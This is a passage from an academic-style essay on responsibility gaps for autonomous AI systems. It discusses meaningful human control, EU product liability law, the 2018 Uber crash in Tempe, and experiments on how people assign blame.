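The charge of begging the question is stronger for some systems than for others. Regulators can count a self-driving car's crashes per mile and compare them with those of human drivers, much as they count a drug's side effects. A failure rate is harder to measure for an AI agent that carries out whatever tasks its users think of, and testing a weapon on civilians would be unethical. In the welfare office, a tolerance level would not be enough, because claimants should get an explanation even if the system rarely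 makes mistakes. But Simpson and Müller were writing about killing in war, not public administration.

### Blame without control

The handbook chapter challenges a different step in Matthias's argument, the claim that people are responsible only for what they can still control. Suppose a driver who knows she has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car at that moment, but she is responsible because she decided to drive knowing that this could happen. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and someone who rides in a self-driving car are responsible for the same reason. They can't know when an accident will happen, but they know, or should know, what kinds of accident are possible. The chapter allows that there may be a gap when the consequences are unforeseeable,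 so it denies only that autonomous AI necessarily creates one.

The comparison is more convincing for the commander than for the passenger. A passenger whose car drives more safely than a person would takes a smaller risk than an ordinary motorist, and people do not blame careful motorists for every accident they knew was possible. Blame requires an unreasonable risk, which brings back the dispute about the standard of care.

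The chapter also argues that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. One purpose of blame is to prevent the same thing from happening again, but a programmer may be able to correct the system without anyone being punished. Another is to affirm the victim's dignity, which a funeral can also do. This reply overlooks what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say about incentives. The prospect of blame can make a company look for a fault before it hurts someone, rather than leave a programmer to correct it afterwards.

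In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, Khomkhunsorn (2025) keeps part of Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's scheme but denies that there is a culpability gap. Like Köhler, Khomkhunsorn treats some harm as a blameless accident. For other cases, Khomkhunsorn proposes a weaker notion of control, under which people can control a system without directing each of its actions, as long as they have designed it as a whole to respond to human moral reasons. On this view, if the system then does unacceptable harm, a designer, operator or supervisor has failed. This argument shows that people could avoid culpability gaps by designing systems well, but not that the systems already in use leave none.

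Khomkhunsorn finds the gaps in accountability and active responsibility more pressing, and attributes them largely to psychology. When a machine works well most of the time, people stop checking it, lose the skill to notice its errors and no longer see its results as their own. Khomkhunsorn calls this "disengagement" and thinks it leaves a gap even if the person can justly be blamed for carelessness. Such a gap is a plausible cause of accidents, though it isn't a gap in Matthias's sense, because there is somebody to hold responsible.

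Khomkhunsorn mainly proposes education in ethics as a remedy, but there is little evidence so far that it works. Vakkuri and colleagues studied five groups of computer science students who used a structured method for ethical decisions while designing a product. The students paid more attention to transparency and responsibility, but the method alone may not have given them lasting motivation.

### Why explanations are not enough

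Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "solutionism" for the belief that new technology or new laws can solve the problem by themselves. The technical version relies on explainable AI, which lets users understand how a system turns inputs into outputs. The two philosophers argue that explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary for closing responsibility gaps.

It is not sufficient, because a few experts may be able to reconstruct a decision long after the event, but that doesn't help a driver who has to predict what the car will do next. An explanation of the algorithm also doesn't show a citizen which of several agencies entered the wrong data. It is not always necessary, because people can be to blame for using a system they know is unpredictable. If a properly trained commander deploys such a system and it unlawfully kills civilians, he is culpable even if nobody can explain what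 it did. The same is true of a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour.

These examples work well for blame but less well for moral accountability, because a doctor who knows that her system is opaque still cannot tell the patient the reason for the diagnosis. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci claim only that some gaps can be closed without explainability, and the moral accountability gap may not be one of them.

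### What the new European liability law settles

The legal version of solutionism relies on new liability rules, such as strict liability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that deciding who pays does not establish who acted wrongly. A rich company may pay and continue as before, and liability does not cover reckless conduct that has not yet caused provable harm.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes it possible to check this objection in detail. The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

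Several of its rules bear directly on the cases philosophers discuss:

- In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning. The preamble states that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and this behaviour causes harm. Matthias's elevator company could therefore not defend itself just by pointing out that the elevator had changed its own parameters.
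- When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. This helps the victim of a crash that involves many firms.
- Victims do not have to explain how an AI system works. If proof is excessively difficult, they need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it unless the company can show otherwise.

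Even so, some victims will get nothing under these rules. The rules cover death, injury, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use. They do not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or violations of privacy by themselves. The executive stranded on the 34th floor would have no claim for the missed meeting, and neither would someone wrongly refused a benefit by a welfare system, though other laws may help them.

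A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Member states may restrict this defence. Where it applies, victims may go without compensation when nobody had reason to expect the harm, which is where Matthias's argument is strongest.

Like strict liability generally, the directive does not settle who is to blame. It also does little to help people get explanations. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, but only as much as is necessary and proportionate for the lawsuit. The directive does not give a patient who only wants to know the reason for a diagnosis a right to an explanation.

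Politicians are still arguing about whether Europe needs more AI liability rules. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal of a separate AI Liability Directive with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Later in October 2026, EU lawmakers were split over whether to bring such rules back, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. A Green member remarked that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in their house. Like Matthias's exploding candle, the charger is an easy case because it obviously malfunctioned. But a welfare system can refuse someone a benefit without any visible fault, and the claimant may need an explanation to tell that something went wrong.

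## Meaningful human control as a way to close the gaps

Liability rules mostly apply after somebody has been hurt. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would rather designers made sure in advance that someone will be able to prevent harm and answer for it. They build on an account of "meaningful human control" that Santoni de Sio had developed with his Delft colleague Jeroen van den Hoven.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Scholars and policymakers widely agreed that people must keep such control over the use of lethal force. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) pointed out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that nobody had a detailed theory of what it was.

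Engineers usually think that a person controls a machine if there is a reliable causal connection between what she does and what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on affects what the machine does, but may have no idea what she is setting off. A person also does not have to act directly on a machine to control it. A commander who properly plans the use of a weapon may be in control of it even if nobody approves each attack.

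### Tracking and tracing

The account adapts a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On their view, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. Someone whose phobia keeps him indoors when a person in the street needs help does not respond to reasons in the right way. Someone who acts because of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but the process is not his own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both ideas to whole systems of machines, people and organisations, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

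- *Tracking*: the system demonstrably and verifiably responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices or layers of software lie between people and the effects.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for its effects.

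Tracking also requires the system to respond to the relevant facts, and not just by luck. Here the account borrows from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A weapon that checks for children near a target meets this requirement only if it would detect children if they were there and would not report any if they were not. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. It did well on such pictures, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was not tracking the difference between the animals. The weapon must also act on what it detects, for instance by calling off the attack when the commander would have reason to.

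A system can meet this condition without supervision if its surroundings are simple enough. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a self-driving car in its own lane with signs it can read. But they doubt that systems that reprogram themselves will demonstrably track people's reasons. This is an important concession to Matthias, because the remedy may not work for the learning automata he wrote about.

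Tracing extends the reasoning about the driver with epilepsy, who is responsible because of an earlier decision. In a complex system, somebody else may have made the earlier mistake. If a pilot cannot avoid a collision because engineers misunderstood the aircraft's software, responsibility may trace back to the engineers. But one person must understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. They think this would leave a responsibility gap.

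Santoni de Sio and Mecacci expect the two conditions to help with the four gaps in different ways:

| Gap | How tracking helps | How tracing helps |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Brings in companies and regulators as well as operators | Prevents both scapegoating and impunity for avoidable harm |
| Moral accountability | Widens the range of people who may owe an explanation | Requires a doctor, for example, to understand the system and her own role in the decision |
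| Public accountability | Does the same for public bodies | Requires officials, and not only contractors, to be able and motivated to explain decisions |
| Active responsibility | Helps designers and policymakers see conflicts between values and their own duty to address them | Gives people the knowledge, capacity, opportunity and motivation to do their duty |

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had turned into a self-driving test car hit and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to supervise the car.

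The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, its design prevented emergency braking and relied on the operator to react. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

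Prosecutors first charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as reported in Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*.

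Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who wrote before the plea, think the legal process relied on a narrow, causal notion of control. Vasquez could have taken over and avoided the crash, so the law treated her as the one in control. Tracking instead directs attention to everyone whose plans and goals the car's behaviour reflected. Uber wanted to develop its technology by testing features on public roads before they were safe. Arizona's authorities allowed such tests in order to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci conclude that Uber and the authorities seem to share moral culpability for the death, and that both owe Herzberg's relatives and the public an explanation.

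The NTSB does not assign blame, and it named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. But its findings also support holding others responsible. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's weak oversight of operators, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department. Uber's failures are better grounds for blaming it than its goals are, since a company with the same goals could have tested its cars carefully.

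Tracing involves asking whether anyone had both the skill and the motivation to prevent the crash. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a gap that could arise if managers and designers had the technical capacity but not the moral motivation, while drivers had the motivation but not the skills. This does not fit Tempe well. The NTSB found that neither Vasquez's experience nor her knowledge of the system was a factor, and that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact if she had been watching. Managers who could have prevented the death but did not care enough to do so would have no excuse either. Somebody was therefore to blame for the Tempe crash, though the blame may have fallen on too few people.

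The case also shows why the wording of the tracing condition matters. Vasquez presumably understood the system and knew that others would hold her responsible, so she might satisfy the 2018 version on her own. The 2021 version also requires that the person have the capacity to comply with her role. This is harder to satisfy, because people tend to stop watching a machine when they seldom have to intervene. The NTSB calls this "automation complacency" and considers long distraction a typical effect.

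### Whom people blame

If supervising a car dulls the driver's attention, it may be unfair to put most of the blame for a crash on the driver. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether the public takes this into account. The researchers, most of them at Delft, recruited 250 people online and excluded twelve who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five stories in which a partly automated car suddenly asks the driver to take over, the driver fails to do so, and the car crashes. The driver was either paying attention or distracted by the car's entertainment system or a wandering mind, for a shorter or longer time. Participants rated on 100-point scales how aware and able the driver was, and how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were.

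Participants held the driver mainly responsible. The manufacturer's estimated responsibility rating was about 56 points lower, and the car's about 65 points lower. Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the situation and less able to take control, but they did not hold these drivers significantly less responsible or shift any responsibility to the manufacturer. It made no significant difference whether the driver had chosen to do something else or had drifted off.

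Beckers and colleagues see this as evidence of a culpability gap, in which the driver gets most of the blame despite being less able to prevent the crash. But many participants reasoned that the driver had chosen to use such a car and should have expected it to fail, which the ratings of ability do not capture. The driver's responsibility would then trace back to that choice. Whether that is fair depends on whether ordinary drivers can be expected to know how quickly supervision wears down attention. The researchers did not tell participants about the evidence on this.

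The stories were also hypothetical, and about four in five participants had rarely or never driven a partly automated car. The jury in Miami, which heard evidence over a whole trial, put a third of the fault on Tesla.

*In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised abstract for a 2026 conference, reports two experiments on a different case, in which a hospital's AI system wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. In the first experiment, 260 people rated the nurse about equally responsible whether she had to approve each decision or only step in when necessary. Ratings changed markedly only when the system ran without her.

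The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the hospital's system met the tracking and tracing conditions. When it did not, participants held the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it more responsible, though these effects were fairly small. They did not hold the nurse less responsible. So people seem willing to blame those higher up for a badly designed system, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would want, but this may not protect the person closest to the accident from becoming a scapegoat.

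### Whose reasons should a system track?

Herman Veluwenkamp, a philosopher now at the University of Groningen, accepts that human control matters but thinks the tracking condition is ambiguous. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) distinguishes between motivating and normative reasons. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain, her belief and her wish to stay dry are her *motivating* reason. But she has no *normative* reason to take it, because nothing actually counts in favour of doing so.

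Mecacci and Santoni de Sio explained tracking in terms of intentions and plans. A car might steer right because its driver intends to leave the motorway, wants to get home and plans to go to bed early. Veluwenkamp objects that such states of mind can be mistaken, and that the theory of responsibility behind the account is about normative reasons. A drug addict who acts on a strong desire has a motivating reason, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to the good reasons she has to stop.

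If systems should track normative reasons, however, tracking may not show who is responsible. According to classical utilitarianism and many related theories, all moral reasons are *agent-neutral*, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. On such a view, the reason to avoid hitting Herzberg was equally a reason for Vasquez, Uber and Arizona. A car that responded to it would not be tracking the reasons of any one of them in particular.

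Veluwenkamp sees three ways forward:

- Defenders of the account can deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, at the cost of rejecting many moral theories.
- They can have systems track motivating reasons, which do belong to particular people. But then they can no longer rely on the theory of responsibility from which they started.
- They can stop using tracking to assign responsibility and leave that to tracing alone. Tracking would still describe how a system should behave.

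He prefers the last option, and the Tempe case suggests that little is lost by choosing it. The case against Uber depends on what its managers knew, or could have known, about the car and its operators, which tracing already covers. Investigators can still use a map of everyone's goals to decide where to look.

### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, go further and argue that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, either nobody deserves blame for a harm, or the blame is indirect and falls on designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators.

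A later paper, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, adds that the very idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. Its argument can be put in four steps:

1. In a responsibility gap, blame is fitting, but it is impossible to blame any human being.
2. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
3. There can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it.
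4. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone, which contradicts the first step.

This argument works only against a strict definition of the gap. It is consistent to say that nobody can fairly be held responsible even though it *seems* that someone should be, because appearances can mislead. Sparrow also doesn't need to claim that blame is fitting. He can argue that using a weapon is wrong if nobody could answer for the deaths it causes.

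Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also try to explain why people believe in responsibility gaps, and this part of their case is stronger. People may overlook an excuse, or fail to look beyond the people directly involved. For example, if a factory's safety officers forget to install a safeguard and a machine injures a worker, its operators may have an excuse, but the safety officers do not. We also should not assume that a robot's act calls for as much blame as the same act by an adult, because a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, whom nobody blames.

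In their view the real problem is a *control gap*, which exists when the causal control an agent has falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine without this ability should at least imitate it well enough to keep the risk to others acceptable. A drunk driver has a control gap, but a sober and careful driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes does not. The gap can exist before anything goes wrong, so Uber's car plausibly had one on every trip without working emergency braking.

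Those who design, make and regulate machines have a duty to prevent or close such gaps. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four methods:

- *Moral agency.* Developers could give a machine the ability to respond to moral reasons itself. This is more realistic for organisations, which the paper also discusses, than for today's machines.
- *Meaningful human control.* Operators who understand a machine and can influence it make up for what it lacks. Uber would have needed a way to keep its operators attentive.
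- *Safety engineering.* Barriers prevent accidents or limit the damage. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking available while its own system was driving.
- *Social control.* Rules restrict where and how people use a machine. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before testing, with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators.

The first two methods increase control, and the other two reduce the risk so that less control is needed. In practice, the four methods are close to the Delft account, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also suggest separate lanes for automated cars and better training for drivers. The main difference is that the four methods aim to make the risk acceptable rather than to ensure that there is someone to hold responsible.

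Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that if an accident is blameless, the risk behind it was morally acceptable, but this is doubtful. Suppose a car has a dangerous fault that no available test could have revealed. The risk is too high, so the car has a control gap, yet its makers have a good excuse. Nobody is to blame for the resulting deaths, but unlike the sober driver's accident, they result from an unacceptable risk. Matthias was worried about this kind of case, and calling the gap a control gap does not solve the problem.

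Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is a difficulty in finding out who is to blame. The grocery trip with its many companies would be an example. A *control misalignment* is a faulty distribution of control, and Uber's reliance on a single inattentive person as the last safeguard could be an example.

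### What defenders of the four gaps can answer

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci can accept much of this. They already allow that some harm is blameless, and the duty to close control gaps resembles what they call active responsibility. Their best reply is that the argument is about blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks themselves say that responsibility gaps, as they define them, concern blameworthiness, and they acknowledge other useful ways to understand the term.

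The patient with the opaque diagnosis and the rejected welfare claimant may be owed explanations even if the systems seldom fail. The newer concepts do not capture this lack of accountability, because neither case has to involve an unacceptable risk of harm, uncertainty about whom to blame or a faulty distribution of control.

Meaningful human control may not be able to supply this explanation. Under the tracing condition, a hospital's doctors should understand the system they use, but if the system is opaque even to its makers, training will not give them that understanding. The hospital would then have to choose a different system or accept a less complete explanation.

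Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call their remedy a "sketch" and leave it to future work to determine how far it can close the gaps. It lacks a standard for how reliably a system must respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that designers may need to set a "reasonable threshold" for this, and Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's account requires an acceptable level of risk. Both accounts therefore depend on the kind of standard that Simpson and Müller were accused of taking for granted. Uber's test car would fail any sensible standard. It is much harder to judge a car that hits fewer pedestrians than human drivers do but sometimes hits one whom a human driver would have seen.
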